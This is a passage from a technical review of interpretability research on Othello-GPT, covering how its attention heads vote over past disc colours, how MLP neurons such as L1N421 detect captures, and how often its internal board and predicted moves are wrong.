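$$A_{ij}^{h} \times w_{k,j}^{m} \times \left( e_Y\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, d_k^{m} \right).$$

These three factors are how much the head reads from that position, how strong the feature is there, and how well the transformed feature matches $Y$. When the match is negative, the earlier feature counts against $Y$.

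The sum is exact apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, but only for the game being analysed, because He and colleagues fix the attention weights and the layer normalisation scaling factor at their values from that game. The method therefore accounts for an activation after the fact and does not predict what a different game would have produced.

They fed the model one randomly chosen game and picked the strongest feature in the third layer's attention output after move 8, in which White played b-4 and captured c-3. The feature is L2A474 (layer 2 counting from zero, attention, feature 474). It describes six tiles near that capture, and its three largest contributors, one from each of three positions, account for all six.

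| Source | Head | At the source | After move 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6, White | 5 | d-2 is mine | d-2 is mine |
| Move 7, Black | 2 | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are mine | c-2, d-3 and e-4 are the opponent's |
| Move 8, White | 5 | c-3 and d-4 are mine | c-3 and d-4 are mine |

Head 5 keeps the labels from White's moves and head 2 reverses those from Black's. This matches the split that He et al. inferred from the attention patterns, in which head 5 reads the player's own moves and head 2 reads the opponent's. For each of the three sources, a single head accounts for more than the whole net contribution (110%, 105% and 113%), because the remaining heads together subtract 10%, 5% and 13%.

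Head 5 reads from move 8 itself as well as from move 6. It copies the colour d-2 had at move 6, along with White's capture of c-3, which the MLP in the layer below had already written to the residual stream at position 8. The same head can therefore carry both current and earlier information.

The paper's tile names for this example are inconsistent. In the main text, White plays b-4 and captures c-3, with d-2 at the other end of the line. A figure caption for the same example gives b-3, c-2 and d-1. The column numbers all differ by one, and the paper's board diagram numbers columns from zero although the text says they start at one, so this is almost certainly a numbering error rather than a different position. This section uses the main text's names.

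A more serious limitation is that this is one feature in one game, and the three sources explain only a small part of its activation. He et al. report that most of the remaining contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning, because the model stores similar information in many features. If so, the three are a fair sample of a larger group, but He et al. do not break down the other contributors.

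### Was anything in the example outdated?

None of the three sources carries an outdated colour. The disc on d-2 was white at move 6 and must still have been white at move 8, because otherwise it could not have closed off the capture. The three black discs were black at move 7, and White did not capture them. The colour of c-3 is new. The example therefore shows the retrieval of old information that is still correct, which is necessary for the conjecture but not sufficient.

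The tile to check is c-3, because Black placed a disc there at move 7 and White captured it at move 8. If the stream at position 7 encodes c-3 as Black's own disc, then head 2, which reads that position and reverses the labels, should write "c-3 is the opponent's" at move 8. That would be false, and it would be the kind of retrieval that He and colleagues conjectured. It would also contribute negatively to L2A474, which includes c-3 as White's own. The feature's negative contributions would therefore show whether this happened, but the published example doesn't include them.

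### A vote over past colours

Better evidence comes from a bachelor's thesis on the 8-layer model, in which the student proposed a "previous color circuit". In the proposed circuit, the heads for own and opponent's moves copy each tile's colour from a range of earlier positions, and the copies add up like votes. Later components would then only need to place the new disc and flip the ones it captures.

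Heads typically attend less to earlier moves, so votes from recent positions count for more. Votes from positions where a player flipped the tile also count for more than votes from those where the tile merely had some colour, because the OV circuits respond to the flipped feature as well as to the colour. When the student passed various directions through the OV circuits, the flipped direction had the largest effect on the output colour. Together, these effects should favour the colour that the tile took when a player last flipped it.

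The votes for a tile come to a weighted sum,

$$V = \sum_j a_j v_j ,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention to position $j$ and $v_j$ is the vote from there. The weights hardly depend on the game. Across 200 games, the attention patterns had an average variance of only 0.0007. A head therefore can't look up the move that last changed a given tile and read from there alone. It reads a fixed spread of positions, and the flipped feature has to make the right one stand out.

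In an invented example, a head at position 19 reads the six positions before it, with black counted as positive and white as negative. A disc was white until Black flipped it at position 16. The representation of the disc at position 18 is wrong because the layers so far have not finished computing that board.

| Position | Weight | Vote | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (wrongly white) | 0.30 | −1 | −0.30 |
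| 17 (black) | 0.22 | +1 | +0.22 |
| 16 (Black flips it) | 0.17 | +3 | +0.51 |
| 15 (white) | 0.13 | −1 | −0.13 |
| 14 (white) | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 13 (white) | 0.08 | −1 | −0.08 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | +0.12 |

The sum is positive, so the head writes the new colour, although four of the six votes are for white. The flip at position 16 decides the result. If it had counted as an ordinary vote of +1, the sum would have been −0.22 and the head would have written white. With these weights, a flip must be worth about 2.3 ordinary votes to outweigh the votes for white. Recency also matters, since the votes would have cancelled exactly if the head had weighted all six positions equally.

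The example is simplified because a real head attends to only one player's moves. The votes in the table would come from two groups of heads, one that keeps the labels and one that reverses them.

The votes at positions 13 to 15 are outdated, while the one at position 18 comes from a partly computed board. The voting treats both alike, so besides copying, it can repair mistakes in the most recent board by drawing on the past ten or so moves (the student's estimate).

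### The disc on D3

The student's own example is similar. In one game, Black flipped D3 at position 16. After the first layer, the stream at position 16 represented D3 as black, but the streams at positions 18 and 19 represented it as white. The second layer's attention then changed D3 to black at position 19. Direct attribution, broken down by head and by the position each head read from, supported the idea that the flip at position 16 caused this change, though the student said only "possibly".

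The student presents this as a simple repair, but White's move at position 19 captures D3, so the black colour that the head wrote there was already out of date. The MLP in the same layer then wrote that D3 had been flipped and was white, mainly through a single neuron. This is an example of the process He and colleagues conjectured, in which attention retrieves a colour that the current move has just changed and a later component overrides it.

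The outdated colour was also useful in this case. White can capture D3 only if it is black, so a component that recognises the capture needs the colour from before the move. If the residual stream had kept D3 as white, it would have matched the final board by accident, and the MLP would have had no black disc to flip. Some retrieval of the old board may be a step in computing the new one.

Results from the 6 × 6 model are consistent with this. *othello gpt 1* reports that linear probes trained to read the board as it was one move earlier did almost as well as probes for the current board. A short rule then gives the current colours from the earlier ones: the mover's discs keep their colour, the opponent's discs change colour if the move captured them, and the newly filled tile takes the mover's colour.

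The post raises and then rejects the idea that the model might apply this rule move by move, since that would take 31 layers and the board seemed to be complete after about five. A probe for the previous board shows that this board is available in the stream, but not that the model computes it first. If the stream encodes the current board and the latest captures, the previous board follows from those.

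### How well the vote describes the heads

The student tested the previous color circuit on 64,000 games by reducing the residual streams to the average stream plus the directions for whether a tile is mine, yours or flipped. The student then passed these reduced streams through the attention layers and probed the results. If the circuit is a complete explanation, the probes should find the same colors with the reduced streams as with the full ones.

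Agreement was 81.8% on filled tiles and fell to 76.8% with only the flipped direction. Flips therefore account for most of the signal that the reduced streams preserve, and the older colours add five percentage points. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, position and tile, and it differed noticeably between the rim and the middle of the board.

These figures compare the circuit with the model's attention output, not with the real board, so the two can match and both be wrong. They agree on 81.8% of tiles, but random guessing would agree on about half, because a filled tile has only two possible colours. The student concluded that the circuit is meaningful but only a rough approximation of something more complicated that the model does. Some of the disagreement may come from the test, which mistakenly left out the direction for a newly placed disc.

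The student also found that different heads apply the circuit to different regions of the board. This helps explain how so few heads can track 64 tiles, since a head can handle some tiles poorly as long as other heads handle them well.

Repeating the vote in each layer should extend the correct board further into the game, because each layer reads boards that the layer below has improved. The student's probes are consistent with this, since in each layer the board is very accurate up to some position in the game and gets worse after that.

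### What the last layer needs

The student's most surprising result came from changing the input to the last MLP. This MLP normally receives the whole residual stream, including everything the six middle layers wrote at the current position. The student gave it only the stream as it stood after the first layer and the output of the last layer's attention, so the middle layers could affect it only through attention.

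The model still worked well. In 1,024 test games, its top prediction was illegal 0.061% of the time, or about once in 1,600 moves. This is almost nine times the intact model's rate of 0.007%. The F1 score, which falls when the model misses legal moves or predicts illegal ones, dropped from 0.993 to 0.961.

The residual stream after the first layer already holds an almost complete list of empty tiles, but information about colours has to come mostly through the last attention layer. The ablation doesn't establish that the model takes its final board from earlier positions, because heads can also read from the current one. About a quarter of the last layer's heads read the moves of the player who just moved, including the latest move, and nearly another quarter read one of the two latest positions. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the board is largely complete by the fifth layer and that the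 heads fixed on the latest positions then read it from there. A finished board from one move earlier would not be enough by itself, because it lacks the latest captures.

When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board representation in the last two layers, the predicted moves hardly changed, which also suggests that those layers make little direct use of the board in the residual stream. The student then tested whether the model needed only a diagonal band of the grid of layers and positions by removing the later layers at early positions and the early layers at late ones, but performance dropped.

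## How does Othello-GPT register that a disc has been flipped?

The vote over past colours gives Othello-GPT roughly the board as it stood before the latest move, and the network then has to apply that move. Placing the new disc is easy, since the move specifies its tile. Finding the captured discs is harder, because each capture depends on at least three tiles in a line. In the random games used in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), a move flips 2.2 discs on average.

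An attention head is poorly suited to registering a flip because its transformation is fixed and its attention weights are nearly constant. It can add up evidence about several tiles, but it can't easily require all of that evidence at once. An MLP can, because its neurons respond nonlinearly to their total input. All the captures that researchers have traced in detail involve MLPs.

### A direction for flipped discs

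Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe on the 8-layer model to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. They scored it with F1 rather than accuracy because a move flips only about two of the 64 tiles, so a probe that never predicted a flip would still be about 97% accurate.

| After layer | Flipped probe (F1, %) | Board probe (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 94.8 |
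| 3 | 91.6 | 97.2 |
| 4 | 94.8 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| 6 | 97.1 | 99.4 |
| 7 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| 8 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

(The paper's notation would place the first row before any layer, but a probe could not read 91% of the board from the latest move alone.)

The two readings improve together. After one layer, the network already represents the captures fairly accurately, even though many colours are still wrong, so it does not finish computing the old board before it starts working out the captures. The 6-layer model behaves similarly. He et al. found dictionary features in its first MLP that combine the latest move with a direction of capture, such as "current move at c-1, flipping the piece on the right".

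To test whether the 8-layer model uses the flipped direction, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its flipped direction from the residual stream. They then compared the model's predicted moves with those that would be legal if the disc had kept its old colour. The predictions averaged 0.486 errors per board, against 1.686 without the edit, so subtracting the direction largely makes the model predict moves as though the disc hadn't been flipped.

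The edit removes 71% of the errors, while the colour edits described earlier removed 96%. Some of the edit's effect may also come from colour. A captured disc always belongs to the player who has just moved, so a probe trained to find captures could partly be detecting ownership. The student who proposed the previous colour circuit made the flipped direction perpendicular to the colour direction before comparing attention heads, but Nanda and colleagues don't mention doing this.

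Cao and colleagues measured the result of a capture more directly, using 1,000 pairs of moves. Each pair consists of two legal moves by the same player from the same position. One move flips exactly one disc, while the other doesn't flip that disc and isn't on any line through it. After the sixth layer, the probe's score for who owns the disc differs by 13.98 logits between the two moves, which changes the odds by a factor of more than a million. By then the model has clearly registered the capture as a change of colour. However, the comparison covers only one layer, so it can't show how the change came about.

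### Three discs in a line

He and colleagues traced one capture in the 6-layer model back to its inputs. The capture is from the game described earlier, where White takes c-3 by playing b-4 at move 8. The second layer's MLP then writes a feature, L1M379 (the "M" stands for MLP), that marks c-3 and d-4 as White's.

The three features that contribute most to L1M379 come from the first layer's attention. Each retrieves one of the last three moves: White's d-2, Black's c-3 and White's b-4. These lie next to each other on a diagonal, so they form a white-black-white line, and the black disc in the middle changes hands. He and colleagues describe the MLP as an AND gate, meaning that it produces its output only when all the inputs are present. An idealised neuron could do this by computing

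$$\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 when the corresponding disc is in place and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Three discs give 1, while two or fewer give 0.

This is about as easy as a capture can be. All three discs are recent and still have the colour of whoever placed them, so the MLP can recognise the line from the moves alone. The capture of C4 at move 5 of the opening example is harder because it depends on D5, which never appears in the move list and has already changed colour three times. He and colleagues do not trace a capture of that kind.

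They also attribute the colour labels to specific heads in the first layer, because heads 6 and 7 both contribute to one of the three attention features and only head 7 contributes to the other two. But head 7 therefore contributes to all three features, even though the moves belong to different players, so the labels can't simply come from having one head for each player.

### Crediting the inputs of an MLP

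He and colleagues needed a way to divide an MLP's output to rank those inputs. An attention layer's output is a sum once its weights are fixed, but an MLP neuron computes $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is its total input and $\sigma$ is a gate that depends on that total. For ReLU, the gate is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when negative.

Their method, Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC), fixes the gate at the value it had in the game under study and divides up what remains. The contribution of an input feature $d_k$ with strength $c_k$ to an output feature $Y$ is

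$$\text{ADC}(c_k d_k) = e_Y\, W_{\text{out}} \left[ \left( W_{\text{in}}\, c_k d_k \right) \odot \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x) \right].$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's whole input, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the weights into and out of its neurons, $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron, and $e_Y$ is the autoencoder row that detects $Y$.

He and colleagues checked the method against direct patching, which removes one input feature and recomputes only the MLP. For 180 output features (the top three in each of six layers, on ten inputs), they listed the five most important input features by each method. The average overlap (intersection size divided by union size) was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four entries overlap by 0.67, so the methods typically disagreed about one input feature in five.

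ADC can't establish that L1M379 comes from an AND gate. Because ADC holds the MLP's gate fixed, the three inputs get the same positive shares whether the MLP requires all of them or just adds them up, and only the constant terms differ. The AND reading is plausible because a capture in Othello requires all three discs. A stronger test would remove one of the three inputs and check whether the feature disappears, but He and colleagues don't report one for this example.

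An input can strengthen a feature by activating a neuron that writes towards it or by silencing one that writes against it, but ADC misses the second effect. Suppose a neuron that writes against $Y$ receives +2 from other inputs and −3 from $d_k$. Its total is −1, so its gate is zero and ADC assigns $d_k$ no contribution. Without $d_k$, the neuron would have output 2 and weakened $Y$. If the network corrects an outdated colour by silencing the neuron that would have written it, ADC won't show the correction.

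ADC also failed on feature L4M319, which it attributed mostly to constant bias terms. He et al. suspect an OR gate of the form $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When either input is present, the ReLU is zero and the constant 1 produces the whole output. Patching also works poorly here, because removing one input doesn't change the output when both are present.

### A rule about one column

The best-understood example in the 8-layer model is a single neuron in the second layer, L1N421. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the main worked example of how the model computes the board. The working notes, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, start from one game in which a player has just taken A4. After the first layer, a probe gives the two players about equal probability of owning C4. After the second layer, the probe correctly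 assigns C4 to the player who took A4.

The notes split this change into contributions along the direction for "C4 belongs to the other player". The stream coming into the second layer contributes −0.07, the attention layer +0.19 and the MLP −0.77. So attention pushes towards the wrong owner, and the MLP pushes the other way about four times as strongly. If the move at A4 captured C4, the attention layer was writing the colour from before the capture, as the conjecture predicts. The notes don't record whether it did, and C4 may already have belonged to the player who moved.

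Several neurons produce the MLP's contribution, and L1N421 contributes the most. When it fires, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. It fires mainly because that player has just taken A4, which it detects both directly from the move's embedding and through L0N260, a first-layer neuron for "A4 is not blank". L1N421 supplies about 37% of the change, and about 60% of its activation comes from A4, so the rule "after A4, assign the column below it to the mover" explains 20–25% of the change in this game. Two other neurons, which also assign tiles in that column to the mover after A4, supply another 30% of the MLP's contribution.

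This rule doesn't always hold in Othello, because a move at A4 might capture discs along its row or a diagonal without flipping any in its column. The notes report a test of the rule on 50 games. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 both belong to the player who took A4. In six, one of the two tiles is blank, and L1N421 does not fire. In the other seven, both tiles are filled but at least one belongs to the opponent, and L1N421 still fires.

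The full rule is therefore "if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, assign B4, C4 and D4 to that player". It doesn't need a condition for D4 because D4 is one of the four central tiles, which are filled from the start.

The condition for B4 depends on another first-layer neuron, L0N377, which fires in exactly the five games where B4 is still blank when a player takes A4, and sends a strongly negative signal to L1N421. In one of these games, the first MLP's total contribution to L1N421 is −0.58, compared with +1.12 in the original game. If B4 is already filled, the signal from the three first-layer heads described earlier keeps L0N377 from firing, so L1N421 can fire. In the sixth game, the blank tile is C4, and the notes contain no explanation of what keeps L1N421 from firing.

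According to the notes, the neuron L1N421 responds to which tiles are filled, not to their colours. It therefore does less than Cao and colleagues describe in their summary, where it fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs. This may be why it can act so early. The model already represents which tiles are filled after its first attention step, but it settles their colours several layers later. A rule that used the colours would misfire less often but would have to act later.

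### What happens after a misfire

L1N421 fires in 44 of the 50 games, and in seven of those 44 (16%) it is wrong about B4 or C4. In these seven games, it signals a capture that never happened, so a head that retrieves the disc's old colour is right. This is the opposite of the mistake in the conjecture. A fixed preference for the newest information would therefore not be enough, because new evidence of a capture has to outweigh the old colour only when the capture is real.

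The notes list the probe's readings of the affected tiles at each layer and count a reading as definite when its probability exceeds 0.8. The table numbers the layers from one.

| Game | Tile | Definite wrong reading | Correct from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C4 | after layer 2 | layer 4 |
| 12 | C4 | after layer 3 | layer 5 |
| 23 | B4 and C4 | after layer 3 | layer 5 |
| 26 | B4 | after layer 1 | layer 4 |
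| 26 | C4 | none, but unclear up to layer 3 | layer 4 |
| 32 | C4 | none, but unclear up to layer 3 | layer 4 |
| 39 | C4 | after layer 1 | layer 4 |
| 47 | C4 | none, but unclear after layer 1 | layer 2 |

All nine tiles are right by the fifth layer. Where the probe found a definite wrong colour, later contributions must have outweighed it. We don't know which components did this, or whether they respond to the error or would have written the same thing anyway. The notes say only that later layers "presumably" correct the misfire. Lin and colleagues add that rules often act in parallel, so it isn't always accurate to describe one as correcting another.

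The misfire may not have caused all of these errors. In games 26 and 39, the wrong colour was already there after the first layer, before L1N421 could act. In game 47, the reading became correct in the same layer as the misfire, so other contributions outweighed it immediately. The misfire best explains the errors in games 4, 12 and 23. A simple test would be to silence L1N421 in those games and check whether the probe finds the right colour sooner, but the notes don't include one.

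### The neuron that overwrites D3

White's capture of D3, described earlier, is a clearer case of an MLP overriding a colour retrieved by attention. The neuron mainly responsible, L1N1411, marks D3 as flipped and white just after attention has restored its old colour, black.

Judging by its input weights, L1N1411 fires when a player places a disc on H7, G6 or F5 and already has one on C2. All four tiles lie on a diagonal through D3, so the C2 disc seems to serve as a fixed anchor, closing off the capture at the far end for any of the three moves. Unlike L1N421, the neuron depends on the anchor's colour, so its rule is closer to Othello's actual rule for flipping discs.

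The thesis doesn't report whether L1N1411 would still have activated if attention had left D3 white, so we don't know whether the neuron needs attention to restore the old colour first. The student did run a partial test, replacing the activations of the MLP's other neurons with their averages. The flip still appeared, so in this game L1N1411 doesn't need the other neurons to produce it.

### Keeping only the neurons that match a rule

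The student then tested whether the same explanation holds for captures in general. Each rule in the test specifies an anchor tile, a direction and the number of discs to flip, from one to six. For example, one rule covers a single flipped disc on the way to an anchor at C2. The board fits 1,036 such combinations. Lin and colleagues count the same number of patterns that can make a move legal, because any line that makes a move legal is also a line of discs that the move captures.

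The student matched neurons to rules by comparing each neuron's average activation when a rule was true with its average when the rule was false, over 10,000 games. A neuron matched a rule if the first average exceeded the second by more than 0.17. Because the activation function in this model never goes below about −0.17, a matching neuron must have a positive average when the rule is true. This is a fairly loose standard, since the neuron's average may also be positive when the rule is false. Most rules matched few or no neurons, while some matched a great many, especially in later layers.

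For each move, the student found the rules that were true, kept only the neurons matching those rules, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. The student then looked at the tiles whose flipped status changed during a layer, according to the probe, and measured how often the reduced layer matched the intact one on those tiles. The baseline was a layer with every neuron's activation replaced by its average.

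Keeping only the matching neurons did no better than the baseline, except in later layers. The better score there is weak evidence for the rules, because so many neurons matched that the layer stayed largely intact. Replacing each matching neuron's activation with its average for true cases didn't help either.

The student had expected the test to succeed because many neurons had weights that looked like capture rules, and two randomly chosen flips had each come from a single neuron. The student took the result as possible mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules, but warned that the code might contain a bug, since only the D3 case had been checked thoroughly.

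Another possible reason for the failure is that the test counted changes in both directions. If the first layer wrongly marks a disc as flipped and the second removes the mark, the test counts the removal as a change to reproduce. But the neurons that remove a false capture don't match any rule that is true for that move, so the test would average them out. It would also average out neurons like L0N377, which stop other neurons from signaling captures. A network that marks flips early and corrects them later would therefore do badly on this test even if many of its neurons followed clear rules.

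### A bag of heuristics?

Lin and colleagues propose that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is often but not always correct. They call this their best guess and say they cannot rule out that the model also learned a single concise algorithm. Besides L1N421, they cite the way the probe's readings rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if many fallible rules each contributed to them. However, they used a single probe, trained on the seventh layer's stream, for every layer, and note that separate probes might give somewhat different results.

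Their most systematic evidence is about legal moves rather than flips. They found 610 neurons that detect the lines that make one particular move legal, each with an F1 above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers cover 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Removing one neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average. Neurons in the last layer suppress the move, since removing one raised its probability by 15%.

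*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended the search to whole layers. Singh, Wen and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each MLP neuron, using the true board, the latest move and the list of flipped discs as inputs. A tree of at most four questions explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. Such neurons are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, where the model computes which moves are legal. The earlier layers, which build the board, seem to work in a more distributed way.

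To test whether the neurons affect the model's predictions, Singh and colleagues removed those matched to one pattern for each playable tile. For tiles outside the middle 4 × 4 area, this reduced the legal move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore affect the moves their trees describe, but in most cases other parts of the model keep the probability from falling that far.

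Cao and colleagues describe this work as finding neurons for the flanking condition, which is accurate if we distinguish two uses of the condition. The model has to find lines that the next disc would flank in order to predict legal moves, and lines that the latest disc flanked in order to update the board. Singh and colleagues test only the first use in their interventions, and they place the previous color circuit outside the scope of their method.

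In the one example that covers flips, on tile G2, two of the four neurons that best detect a flip write the tile's new owner to the residual stream. The other two do something else related to the tile. The decision trees received the true list of flips as an input, so a good match shows that a neuron responds to a flip, but not how the network computes that the flip happened.

In another experiment, they trained a linear probe to read the board after the sixth layer, deleted the directions it used and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance for three options. A linear probe therefore can't find a second copy of the board in the stream at that depth, so a correction has to add new evidence about a disc's colour along the same directions as the old evidence.

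The evidence fits the bag of heuristics better for legal moves than for flips. For flips, it consists of a few neurons and one failed general test, which allowed only exact rules about a single line. L1N421 covers several possible captures at once and ignores the colours, so it isn't such a rule. An account based on many rough, overlapping rules could therefore be consistent with the student's result, but it would be harder to test because some mixture of rough rules could produce almost any pattern of activity.

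In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of an 8-layer model, without choosing rules in advance, and counted which tiles the most informative features described. In the first layer, these were mostly corners and edges. Central tiles became more prominent in the second and fourth layers, and they suggest that the features there could be tracking flips, since discs in the centre change colour often. This evidence is correlational, because they did not test whether the model uses the features.

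Du and colleagues also looked for features that mark a disc as stable, meaning that no later move can flip it. A stable disc's recorded colour can't become outdated, so a model that detected stable discs could safely keep copying their colours. The researchers found features that matched their stability labels, mostly in the second to fourth layers. But by their description, the labels treat any edge disc next to a stable one as stable, regardless of colour. A white disc beside a black corner disc would be labelled stable, although Black can capture it along the edge. The features also varied between training runs, and the researchers acknowledge that these features may represent simpler facts about edges and corners.

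## When does Othello-GPT end up with the wrong board?

Othello-GPT's internal board is wrong far more often than its moves are. In the second half of a game, linear probes find at least one tile with the wrong label increasingly often, but the model's top prediction is illegal only about once in 1,700 positions. Both kinds of error must occur for the conjecture about outdated states to hold, because it is a conjecture that wrong discs sometimes lead to wrong moves.

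### How often the moves are illegal

Published error rates for the trained 8-layer model run from 0.01% to 11.5%, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Top prediction illegal, random games | 0.01% |
| Li and colleagues | Same, model trained and tested on championship games | 5.17% |
| Li and colleagues | Same, untrained model | 93.29% |
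| *How High Is 0.6?* | Top prediction illegal, random games | 0.06% |
| *How High Is 0.6?* | Same, straight after a pass | 1.33% |
| Cao and colleagues | Calculated chance of an illegal move at any point up to move 58 | 7.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | Generated games with at least one illegal move | 11.5% |

Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test. The model learned from random games, so it spreads its probability fairly evenly over the legal moves, and an illegal move counts as an error only if it is more probable than every legal one. Suppose eight legal moves get 12% each and one illegal move gets 4%. The top prediction is legal, but sampling from these probabilities would produce the illegal move once in 25 tries on average.

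Cao and colleagues drew moves in this way. They had the model generate 1,000 games, of which 885 were legal throughout. They also calculated the risk of an illegal move from the model's own probabilities, which gave 7.1% at move 58. Their main text presents this as the chance that the next move is illegal, but their appendix defines it as cumulative:

$$1 - \prod_{t' \le t} \left(1 - p(t')\right),$$

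where $p(t')$ is the probability that the model gives to illegal moves at step $t'$. The 7.1% is therefore the chance of going wrong at any point up to move 58, which works out at roughly 0.13% per move. A cumulative risk grows even if every move is equally risky, so the rising curve is not evidence that later moves are harder.

The calculation also leaves out positions where a player has to pass, and it drops each game after its first illegal move, so the average at move 58 covers only games with no earlier illegal moves. This is probably why the calculation's result is lower than the 11.5% of games that went wrong.

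*How High Is 0.6?* reports that Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions, and that the error rate right after a pass was about 23 times the overall rate. If each of the 1,000 games had one pass, about 13 of the 34 errors would have come right after a pass. The overall rate is about six times the one that Li and colleagues reported, for no obvious reason.

### How often the board is wrong

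In the last layers, the linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained label about 99.5% of tiles correctly, which leaves an average of 0.32 wrong labels per 64-tile board. If the errors were independent, 27% of boards would have at least one. The errors probably cluster on difficult boards, which would make the true share lower.

The student who proposed the previous color circuit found that, in every layer, the model's accuracy on discs falls after some point in the game. These accuracy curves leave out empty tiles, which the model identifies almost perfectly. Because a late board has few empty tiles, including them would make accuracy fall late in the game even if the model tracked each disc equally well throughout. The student's curves fall without them, so the discs themselves do get harder to track.

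Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model computes the board before it computes the legal moves. For each position, they found the earliest layer in which their probe labels all 64 tiles correctly. They also applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream at each layer and found the earliest one in which the top $N$ predictions are exactly the $N$ legal moves. From around move 30, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happens more often as the game goes on. Positions where no layer has a fully correct board also become more common. The paper shows these proportions only in a chart, without exact numbers.

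Requiring all 64 tiles to be right is strict, since one wrong disc in a corner may not affect any legal move. The trend also held under two looser criteria: requiring only 90% of tiles to be right, and checking only a minimal set of tiles that makes each legal move playable.

They suggest two possible reasons for the drop in accuracy, but their results don't show which is right. Late in the game, each remaining empty tile is more likely to be a legal move, so the model might be able to predict legal moves with simpler rules, such as checking whether a tile is empty and surrounded by one player's discs. Getting every colour right would then matter less. Alternatively, the model may have learned such rules because it can't compute the whole board in a long game.

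The board still affects the model's late moves, though. Editing one tile after move 30 reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions for the altered board from 1.988 to 0.112. The unedited figure, 1.988, also roughly measures how much a single disc matters, because it compares predictions for one board with the legal moves on another that differs by one disc. The corresponding figure for the main set of test positions is 2.72. So a wrong disc usually changes the list of legal moves, although somewhat less in the second half of the game.

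This makes the rarity of illegal moves surprising. If one board in ten had a wrong disc that made one illegal move look as good as each of nine legal moves, the top prediction would be illegal about 1% of the time, 17 times as often as *How High Is 0.6?* found. Either most of the wrong labels are on discs that don't affect which moves are legal, or the model has other information that helps it avoid illegal moves, or some of the errors are the probe's rather than the model's.

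### What a never-updated board would score

Probe accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate an outdated board would be. *How High Is 0.6?* provides one reference point, a classifier that labels each tile without simulating captures. Given only the tile's location and the move number, it labels 62% of tiles correctly. Adding information about the last four moves raises this to 66%. Adding whether anyone has played on the tile, who did, and how long ago raises it to 80–81%.

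The final version is essentially a board on which nobody ever flipped a disc. Most of its 81% accuracy comes from empty tiles, which are identifiable from the move list. On occupied tiles it is right only 64–65% of the time, when guessing between the two colours would be right about half the time. The average board over a whole game has about 34 discs, so about 12 would have the wrong colour, compared with 0.32 wrong tiles for the probe in the model's last layers.

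Leaving every disc in its original colour would probably do even worse than this classifier. The classifier trained on real positions, so it can learn, for example, that a disc placed long ago has probably changed colour.

Othello-GPT's heads usually retrieve much more recent boards. A random move fills one tile and flips 2.2 discs on average, so a board from one move earlier, with its labels properly reversed, has about 3.2 wrong tiles and an accuracy of 95%. The model's board has about a tenth as many errors, so later contributions must correct nearly all the outdated colours its heads retrieve.

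An older linear probe reached 74.5% accuracy with the labels black, white and empty. This is below the baseline classifier's 80% for the same labels, so it is not evidence that the model tracks flips.

### A vote that fails

The vote over past colours described earlier shows how a correction can fall short. There, the new colour, black, won by 0.12 because the flip at position 16 counted as three ordinary votes. If it counts as two, the sum becomes

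$$-0.30 + 0.22 + 0.34 - 0.13 - 0.10 - 0.08 = -0.05,$$

and the head writes the old colour. The evidence that the disc is black is still there, but it is too weak to outweigh the rest. This is the kind of imbalance that the conjecture describes.

The outdated votes are only part of the cause. The three from positions 13 to 15 together contribute −0.31, and the vote from the partly computed board at position 18 contributes −0.30. Removing the three outdated votes changes the total to +0.26, and removing only the vote from position 18 changes it to +0.25. Either change gives the right answer, so an experimenter who tried only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the cause.

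If the attention heads in one layer fail to update a disc's colour, the final board can still be right. The next layer's heads combine their outputs again using better information, and an MLP may detect the capture independently. For the model to play an illegal move, the error has to persist through these later steps, affect a disc that determines whether a move is legal, and give an illegal move a higher probability than every legal one. If the program samples its moves, a less probable illegal move can also be drawn by chance.

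### Other ways to get the board wrong

The model may have too few layers for a long game. The student's curves fit this explanation, because each additional layer keeps the board accurate for longer. The 6-layer model also makes legal moves slightly less often than the 8-layer one, but it is much narrower too, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. If depth is the main problem, errors should depend on how many captures determine a disc's colour, rather than on the move number itself. Too few layers can also produce outdated boards, since a disc keeps its old colour if the model runs out of layers before computing its capture.

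Sorting the errors in Othello-GPT's final board into false flips and missed flips would help identify their causes. A misfiring rule, such as neuron L1N421's, signals a capture that never happened, so it could cause a false flip. A missed flip could come from either a missing rule or outdated information too strong for later layers to correct, and the error alone wouldn't show which. In every L1N421 misfire that researchers have traced, the model still got the affected tiles right, so no known illegal move comes from that neuron.

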